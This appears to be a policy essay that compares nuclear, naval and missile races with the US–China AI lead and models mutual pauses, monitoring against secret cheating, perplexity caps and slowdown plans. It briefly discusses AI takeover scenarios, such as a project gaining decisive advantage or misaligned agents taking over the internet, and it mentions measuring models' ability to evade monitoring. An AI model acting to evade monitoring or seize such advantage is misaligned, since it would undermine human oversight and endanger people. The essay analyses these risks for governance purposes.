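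The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. It expected the weapon to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. These ranges are consistent because the area destroyed grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy. The committee wasn't sure the Super would be cheaper than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed.

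The committee's main objection was moral, since the Super could hardly be used except to kill civilians in enormous numbers. But its members also had to explain why the United States could safely hold back if the Soviet Union didn't. The majority doubted that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, and thought that an American programme wouldn't deter it from trying. If it built and used the weapon, "our large stock of atomic bombs" could do comparable damage in return. On this view, the margin the United States needed was a stockpile big enough to retaliate, which it could have without being first with every new weapon.

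The committee wanted to give up one line of development and keep the lead in the others. It wanted more plutonium and uranium, atomic bombs for the battlefield, and tests of "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

The committee's members disagreed about what kind of promise to make. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that nobody should ever produce a Super. Rabi and Enrico Fermi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test even without inspections. When the government examined Oppenheimer's loyalty in 1954, its lawyer pressed him on whether he had opposed only a crash programme. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that the majority's statement opposed the programme itself, although he said the committee had told the Commission its opposition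 couldn't be permanent and unqualified.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, led by the physicist Edward Teller, thought the Soviets would eventually build one. They thought holding back would therefore make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. President Truman sided with them in January 1950. That August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design the following year.

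The resulting lead can be anything from nine months to three years, depending on which tests one compares.

| What counts as the milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bomb with some fusion | Spring 1951 | August 1953 | About 27 months |
| First true superbomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 37 months |
| First superbomb practical for aircraft | March 1954 | November 1955 | 21 months |
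| American superbomb, then any Soviet fusion bomb | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |

The last row makes the race look nearly even because it compares devices that were not equivalent. York puts the yield of the Soviet device of August 1953 at a few hundred kilotons, probably less than that of the largest American bomb that used no fusion. The American superbomb of 1952 had released ten megatons, more than 20 times as much as the Soviet device. By the end of 1955, the ratio between the two sides' largest explosions had fallen to about five, using York's estimate of the Soviet yield, but the difference in yield had grown from under ten megatons to about twelve.

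### Could the United States have waited?

York used these dates to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. The Soviet test of August 1953 would then have alarmed the United States into starting a crash programme, which would have benefited from faster computers and three more years of theory. York expected that programme to produce a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

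In York's "worst plausible" case, the United States holds back and the Soviet Union still tests its superbomb in November 1955, as it really did. The United States then loses its whole three-year lead in this weapon and ends up between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought a delay of a few months would have been harmless, because a country needs years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States could build them faster. The United States would also still have had about twelve times as many warheads. In the case York considered most likely, the Soviet Union would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to develop its superbomb, with no American explosion to prove that a better design existed and no fallout from it to analyse.

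Some of York's argument is open to doubt. Soviet weapons scientists later said they had learned nothing useful from the fallout. If so, they learned only that a superbomb was possible. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. That is strong evidence against both countries holding back, but York already gave that outcome much less than an even chance, and the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

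A bigger weakness is that York's worst case depends on the United States getting a warning. The warning came from a large intermediate bomb that the Soviet Union happened to build first, a step the Americans skipped. If Soviet designers had skipped it too, the United States would not have learned of the superbomb until November 1955. By York's own estimate of how long a crash programme takes, the United States would then have been two to three years behind. York, like the committee, thought the existing atomic bombs would have been enough in that case.

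The episode suggests that before giving up a particular advance, a leader in AI should check whether it would see the follower coming in time to respond, and whether what it already has would protect it if it didn't. York makes a good case that the United States met the second condition in the 1950s, and it was probably lucky on the first.

### When more warheads stopped mattering

The committee's idea that a certain number of bombs is enough became official doctrine in the 1960s. Robert McNamara's Defense Department calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads exploded over the Soviet Union would kill about 30% of its population and destroy 76% of its industry. Doubling that to 800 raised the figures only to 39% and 77%. Past a certain point, a twofold lead in delivered warheads made little difference to the damage either side could threaten.

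The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came closest to testing whether a nuclear lead mattered. By the end of that year the United States had 25,540 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,322, a ratio of almost eight to one. Many of the Soviet weapons couldn't reach American territory. *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) counts only 138 Soviet long-range bombers. Although the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, six of President Kennedy's advisers, including McNamara, wrote twenty years later that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered. They credited American conventional forces around Cuba, and said that the chance of even a few warheads landing on American cities had been enough to make them cautious.

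Political scientists still disagree about whether a nuclear advantage helps a country get its way. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig found that countries with more warheads than their opponents tended to do better in nuclear crises, while Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons gave countries no clear advantage when they made threats. There have been few such crises, so the results can depend on how researchers code a handful of them.

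The later record fits the idea of sufficiency better. The Soviet Union passed the United States in warheads in 1978 and had almost twice as many by 1986, but it gained nothing obvious from this and collapsed five years later. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimated that China had about 250 warheads when the United States had 4,650 in its military stockpile, but still judged China's arsenal capable of enormous destruction. China accepted being behind by a factor of ten or more for half a century, and only recently began a rapid build-up.

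Each country needed enough weapons that would survive a first strike, and total numbers are a poor guide to that. Norris and Cochran report that only 15% to 20% of Soviet missile submarines were at sea at any time, and the Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert. A new technology for finding submarines could have made a great difference without changing the warhead ratio. So a country that plans to rely on sufficiency in AI would have to identify the AI equivalent of a surviving warhead. The best candidate is still the nuclear deterrent, if Arbel and Tokson are right that AI can't neutralise it.

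### Battleships and ratios

Battleships existed largely to fight other battleships, so naval powers cared about relative strength from the start. In 1889 Britain formally adopted the two-power standard, which required its navy to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then those of France and Russia. The standard set the required lead as a ratio between Britain's fleet and the combined fleets of two followers. Britain could therefore lose its margin even if neither France nor Russia gained on it, if a third country built enough ships to overtake the weaker of the two.

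In December 1906 Britain put HMS *Dreadnought* into service. It had ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. It was so much better that it devalued every older battleship, including those in Britain's own fleet, which was the largest. Britain had been ahead by dozens of battleships, but counting only ships of the new type, it had one and its rivals had none.

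CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that major innovations change the relative value of what countries already have, and applies this to AI. A leader's stock of chips, data or trained models could lose value in the same way if a new method made a different resource scarce.

Britain's decision may have been less reckless than it looks on this account. The United States and Japan were already planning ships with many more heavy guns, so holding back might not have saved the old fleet. By moving first, Britain started the new race ahead, and its shipyards were faster than Germany's. The first German equivalent, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. By a common count, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers when war began in August 1914 and Germany had 17, a ratio of 1.7 and a gap of 12 ships.

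Britain had meanwhile lowered its required margin by quietly dropping the two-power standard. In 1912 Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, announced that the aim was now to have 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. Britain met the new target in 1914.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with 525,000 tons each for the first two and 315,000 for Japan. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%, because they believed that an attacking fleet had to be 1.5 times as large as the defender's. By that rule, the American fleet would be slightly too small to attack if Japan had 70%, since it would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as large, which was more than enough. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions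 and knew that the delegation would settle for 60%.

This is effectively the ratio form of a contest function, with a sharp threshold. The ratio also covered only one measure of naval strength. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed to build more cruisers instead. By December 1941, when Japanese aircraft sank American battleships at Pearl Harbor, the number of battleships was no longer the best measure of a navy.

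### Leads that didn't exist

The atomic bomb project began partly as an attempt to catch up. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany was ahead. But the German army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to work. The United States had been years ahead, as became clear in November 1944, when an Allied intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg about the German program.

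That discovery did not slow the project down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb, but almost no one else left for that reason. The United States was still at war with Japan, and by then the project had its own momentum. A leader may keep racing after the reason for the race has disappeared.

The same mistake occurred twice in the following decade. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers by 1960, which led to fears of a "bomber gap". Norris and Cochran put the actual 1960 number at 121. By April 1956 the United States already had more than 1,100 B-47 bombers able to carry thermonuclear weapons, though they needed overseas bases or aerial refuelling to reach Soviet targets.

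After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign. In September 1961 a new estimate, based partly on satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The earlier forecast was at least 20 times too high. The United States was ahead, but it still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

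The United States also underestimated Soviet progress. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, which was four years too late. A leader that makes this mistake may spend slack it doesn't have, while overestimating the follower wastes slack that could have gone to safety. Norris and Cochran add that American agencies often disagreed about Soviet forces, partly because their estimates reflected different biases. An air force that wants more bombers has a reason to overestimate how many the other side has, and an AI company asking for fewer rules may have a similar reason to overestimate its competitors.

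### Bostrom's six races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the dates at which countries first had six strategic technologies. The gaps between the first country and the second were very roughly as follows.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
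| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Bostrom noted that these lags are longer than a fast takeoff, which he defined as lasting minutes to days, and shorter than a slow one, which would last decades. If the next leader in AI had a lead of this size, a fast takeoff would probably be over before anyone caught up, while a slow one would give others plenty of time to catch up. The American lead over China, at four to nine months, is towards the lower end of the range of these lags.

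The table has only six cases, and they are not independent. The same two countries came first and second every time, so the table describes one rivalry more than technology races in general. The leads also depend on which milestones are chosen. The hydrogen bomb lead could have been 9 months instead of 36, and the human spaceflight lead could have been 10 months instead of 1, because the first American in space didn't go into orbit.

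The selection of cases may bias the lags in both directions. Both superpowers treated these technologies as urgent, which probably made the follower faster than usual. The table also omits leads that lasted because the follower gave up, since they have no lag to report. For example, the United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so since. Technologies that spread too quickly to be remembered as races are missing as well.

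Most of the famous cases are also government weapons projects with a clear end point. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) suggests comparing AI with the steel and chemical industries of the late nineteenth century instead. If companies drive progress in AI and military uses stay close to civilian ones, many countries could develop it at about the same time, and first-mover advantages would be hard to keep. The article was about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, but its comparison still fits the many Chinese companies selling models today better than the Manhattan Project does. It fits a takeoff inside one secretive company much less well.

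AI differs from the earlier races most in its speed. The number of American warheads doubled about every 19 months between 1949 and 1959, while the length of tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling every 3.6 months. A nine-month lead in AI is therefore two and a half doublings, which would have taken the American nuclear programme about four years. A four-month lead corresponds to nearly two years of the warhead build-up. At its upper end, the present American lead is comparable to the atomic monopoly when measured in doublings, though it is only a fifth as long in time. An hour of task length isn't comparable to a warhead, so these figures don't measure what either lead is worth, but they show that carrying over Bostrom's lags in months would be misleading.

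At today's pace, task length would double more than 13 times during a lag as long as the atomic one (49 months), growing about 12,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a lead can be dangerous even without explosive growth. It gives at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage if the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Bostrom's chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion* allows for doubling times of seconds in some scenarios, once a system does most of the work of improving itself.

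If catching up speeds up as much as research does, lags will shrink in proportion and the old ratios may still be a fair guide. The Soviet bomb took four years partly because reactors and uranium mines take years to build, even with good spies. A follower in AI needs chips and power stations, which also take years to build, but it can copy a finished model in hours. Past races are therefore a better guide to how long a shortage of computing power might last than to how long a secret might be kept.

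## Would a mutual pause preserve the lead?

If both sides stop at once, the capability gap stays the same for as long as both keep to the agreement, so the leader can spend months on safety. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time the leader has to respond if the follower secretly restarts.

In Gan's main example, a two-year mutual pause cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 5.7. By the end of the pause, the follower can do its own research four times as fast as at the start. Copying doesn't speed up in this way, so the catch-up time falls by about half rather than three-quarters.

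The response window is the time between the start of a secret advance and the last moment when the leader can decide to restart and still stay ahead. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Suppose the leader can restart immediately and inspectors always discover a secret advance within ten months. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs twelve months to catch up, so the inspectors have at least two months to spare. If it restarts a year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months, and inspectors who take the full ten months are too late.

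### When does cheating pay?

Gan models the agreement as a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These payoffs rest on assumed values that aren't based on evidence. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4, and expects half of that control if both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 90% of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5.

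Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring helps because a country that discovers cheating can restart, which brings both payoffs back to 1.0. The threat is believable because restarting is better than waiting and getting 0.6. If inspectors find a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). Compared with an open race, undetected cheating gains a country 2.2 and cooperation gains it 1.5. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

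2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5

Inspectors need only a 32% chance of finding the advance in time. For a window of length w, the level of monitoring, m, must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

The monitoring must also cost each country no more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Gan assumes that this cost is 27 × m.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over |
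|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain falls to zero at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Before then, an agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because racing is also an equilibrium.

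### What makes an agreement last longer?

This table shows how the last month in which cooperation is possible moves when one assumption changes.

| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
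| Leader expects 60% of the control in a race instead of half | 2.9 |
| Follower's own research is worth 7% of the leader's computing power instead of 1.7% | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research is worth 18% of the leader's computing power | 2.5 |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. Gan's simulations suggest that it cuts the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the assumed 10% risk raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. The figure for cheaper monitoring depends partly on when the pause ends, because a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule at month 36.

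A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it may also give the leader a larger share of control in a race. If it does, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat.

The last two rows are probably the most realistic. Estimates of China's computing power suggest that it could catch up in seven and a half to nine months if the United States halted, which is closer to the followers in those rows than to the one in the main example. At the assumed cost of monitoring, an agreement with such a follower lasts two and a half to eight months. If monitoring cost half as much, interpolating between Gan's results suggests the agreement would last about a year and a half to two years.

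If the follower copies nothing and has as much computing power as the leader, an agreement can start at the assumed cost only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead. The required lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's computing power, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. A longer lead can therefore make up for a smaller advantage in computing power, and vice versa.

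The follower also has to worry about the leader cheating. Gan assumes the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond, but if that time shrinks as the leader adds chips, the pause in the main example lasts only until month 12.4.

The shrinking window is a much firmer result than the dates, which depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. If Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the simulated takeoff, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

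The minimum monitoring needed to deter a country from cheating may not reassure its rival, because a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to give up about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### How much safer is a mutual pause?

In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause with safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 27%, hardly better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, since a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months. A 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7%, and a 36-month one to 2.3%. But in the main example, the agreement can't last even 24 months.

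These low figures again assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes its takeoff. If the follower also has to complete a takeoff, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%, because the follower goes through the dangerous levels with much less safety knowledge than the leader.

The follower's safety research also matters more if the takeoff is slow. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a 36-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 10.3%, even if the danger ends when the first country finishes. The follower causes 8.9 percentage points of that risk. If the follower matches the leader's safety research, the total falls to 1.5%.

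### Plan A's five years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer pause. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. By Gan's equations, even half-price monitoring would stop being enough about three years into this five-year pause.

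Plan A tries to prevent this by controlling the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, which auditors from each side could inspect. The technology for monitoring these sites would take one or two years to prepare.

If new chips also go only to audited sites, a secret project can't grow during the pause, and the response window no longer shrinks as it does in Gan's model. The untraced 1.5% could still matter, because it equals about 2% of the American total if the United States has about three-quarters of the world's advanced chips, as it did in 2024. The follower in Gan's model manages with research worth only 1.7% of the leader's computing power, so a country that hid all the untraced chips could run a secret programme of similar strength.

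A country could also break the agreement openly by seizing the audited sites on its territory. It would have all the chips that had accumulated there, but its rival would know at once and would only need to restart quickly.

Plan A's pause also comes at a more dangerous point. In Gan's model, AI at the level of top experts makes research ten times as fast as at the start of the takeoff, with the same number of chips. Under the square-root rule, that is equivalent to having a hundred times as many chips. Hidden chips would therefore help a cheater far more in 2035 than when AI first automated coding. Gan's model ends at that level, so it can't predict when Plan A would fail.

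### Can perplexity set the limit?

Unlike a full pause, an agreement that allows some progress needs a unit to measure it. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

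Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

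A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of checking a model's written reasoning.

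Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on chips would miss those gains, but they show up in a model's perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but gives three drawbacks of using it as a limit. Loss misses what models learn after pretraining, including gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can also shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their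 scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o3 is 12 points more capable. A measure of a lead must at least rank models correctly, and loss doesn't always do that. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

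Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game than one number, but the companies would have to agree on how to weigh the measures when the results conflict.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 1,200 on the same passage. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model would look close to Pachocki's danger zone and the first far from it.

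A shared test could fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily assemble one, but they worry more about cheating. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing it, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

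The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because nobody knows how predictable text is. A drop of 0.02 could be a small or a large share of the improvement still possible.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast AI would progress under a cap. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. By this estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, though the 95% range is 35% to 75% of the old speed. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially once a cap gives companies more reason to improve their later training.

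If it does apply, a cap that only American companies followed would have much the same effect as Alder slowing to half speed, which kept Alder in front but shrank its lead, measured in catch-up time, by almost half.

### Ceilings, chips and speed limits

Suppose Alder has 157 index points and Birch has 150, both gain 14 points a year, and they agree that neither may go above 160. Alder reaches the ceiling in less than three months, and Birch reaches it in less than nine if it keeps up its pace. Alder's lead is then gone, although both have kept the agreement, because a common ceiling stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up.

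If they instead agree to gain no more than seven points a year, the gap stays at seven points. After a year, Alder has 164 points and Birch has 157, the level Alder had when the agreement began. The calendar lead has doubled from six months to twelve. But the speed limit gives Alder no more time, because if Alder stopped and Birch returned to its old speed, Birch would still catch up in six months, or sooner if it had added chips.

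A limit on chips can preserve the lead or shrink it, depending on its terms. Suppose Alder has 500,000 chips and Birch has 100,000. If both stop adding chips, the ratio stays at five to one, much like the ratios fixed by the naval treaties. If each may add 100,000, the gap stays the same but the ratio falls to three to one. If each may have up to 500,000, Birch can eventually match Alder, and would then catch up much sooner if Alder stopped.

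| Limit | Follower's position if both comply | What can build up unused |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling on capability | Draws level | Chips and algorithms |
| Both sides' capability frozen | Gap stays, but catch-up time shrinks | Chips and algorithms |
| Common ceiling on perplexity | Draws level in pretraining, but may stay behind in later training | Chips and pretraining algorithms |
| Same number of index points a year | Gap stays and calendar lead grows | Chips and algorithms |
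| Both sides' chips frozen | Ratio of chips stays, but better algorithms can still change the lead | Little, since companies can use what they have |

Larsen and colleagues warn that unused progress can leak, or let a company that breaks the limit catch up very quickly. A leak helps the follower most, because the leader already has the algorithms. They still support a perplexity cap, but would much prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. They think current pretraining may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the cap.

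Companies can also set limits as lengths of time. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

If the six weeks delay the release by a full six weeks, they use up 15% to 35% of a four-to-nine-month lead over China, but probably exceed Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI. The 14-day wait uses up less of the lead, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Like any fixed delay, though, it gives up more capability as AI progress speeds up.

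## How does the choice of measure change the recommended strategy?

People who roughly agree on how far ahead the United States is give it conflicting advice. Some want American companies to slow down now, others want a longer lead or an agreement with China first, and others don't want them to slow down at all. They disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, but they also measure the lead in different units, and changing the unit changes some of their advice.

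### Slow down at home

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow American companies without waiting for China. The simplest is a pause until better rules are ready. The government would then either require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety research, or let them do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A limit on each company's risk would come last, because it needs the most preparation.

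Each rule has its own unit, so a faster pace of AI progress would affect each one differently.

| Rule | Unit | If AI progress doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Months | Each month gives up twice as much capability |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety | Share of each company's chips | The remaining 5% produces more progress |
| Research only with older models | Months | Researchers' models are twice as many index points behind the newest |
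| Limit on risk | Chance of catastrophe per month | Companies must slow down if the extra speed is dangerous |

Nine months of progress multiplied task length by 2.4 at the pace of early 2025, and multiplies it by 5.7 at the recent pace. The nine-month rule therefore already holds researchers back much more than it would have in early 2025. The AI Futures Project likes that the rule has the most effect in a fast and risky takeoff. People who doubt such a takeoff will happen also have less reason to object to the rule.

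Nine months is long compared with the American lead, though. If a model is released three months after it is trained, as Anthropic's first Mythos model was, then nine months after training it has been out for six months, which is about how far behind the best Chinese models are. American companies would then be doing AI research with models roughly as good as the ones their Chinese rivals build for themselves, although the American companies would still have far more chips.

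The minimum shares depend on the ratio of chips between the two countries. Suppose American companies put 5% of their chips into capability research and Chinese companies put in half of theirs. If the United States has five times as many chips, as in 2024, its companies would use half as many for this research as China's. If it has eleven times as many, they would use slightly more than China's. So the same rule could let China overtake in the first case and keep the United States ahead in the second. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capability, as much as another 5% of the chips would. But companies would have to publish that research, so China would benefit too.

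The group replies that the United States could speed up again if China began to catch up. This works under any measure of capability, because it requires knowing only who is ahead and how soon that could change. The limit on risk could also loosen if China accelerated, or tighten if China adopted similar rules. But the reply depends on a quick return to full speed. Under the nine-month rule, companies would still have their newest models and could use them for research the same day, whereas the minimum shares would require them to take chips back from customers first.

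A milder approach would slow only public releases. mtslive speculates that American companies could coordinate to do this without slowing their internal work nearly as much, leaving followers with less to copy. The public lead might shrink while the internal lead grew, so people who tracked only public models could conclude the policy had failed.

### Coordinate without losing the lead

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he had a plan with three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

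1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Kornick (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* that Amodei compared the third step to arms limitation talks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

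Amodei argues that coordinated pacing need not make companies lose their commercial advantage or the United States lose its lead. The first step uses up almost none of the lead under any measure. Whether the second step preserves the lead depends on what counts as preserving it. When Alder slowed to half speed in the earlier example, it stayed in front indefinitely, but its lead shrank by a quarter when measured in months and by almost two-thirds when measured in index points. In that example, Amodei's claim holds if the United States only has to stay first, but not if it has to keep a lead as large as the one it has now. Even that result assumed a follower that relied on copying for 80% of its progress.

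The claim is harder to defend for a slowdown as long as Amodei wants. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's rule as "democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead". That lead is four to nine months, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Suppose AI would reach a critical level in 12 months at full speed, and China is six months behind. If American companies take an extra year, they reach that level in month 24, and China reaches it in month 18 unless something slows it down too.

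| Extra time the United States takes | China's speed if both arrive together | China's speed if the United States keeps its six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 75% of today's | 60% |
| 24 months | 50% | 43% |

Some of this slowdown would happen by itself, because China would have less to copy. Amodei wants export controls to slow China further. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. If chips were the only limit on China's research, Gan's square-root rule implies that cutting its speed to 60% would require taking away 64% of its research chips.

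Controls work mainly on new chips, so they create slack slowly. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei predicting that his measures would significantly widen the American lead "over the next 3-5 years". He also worries that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. If he is right about both, much of the extra lead would come after companies first needed it.

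### Widen the lead first

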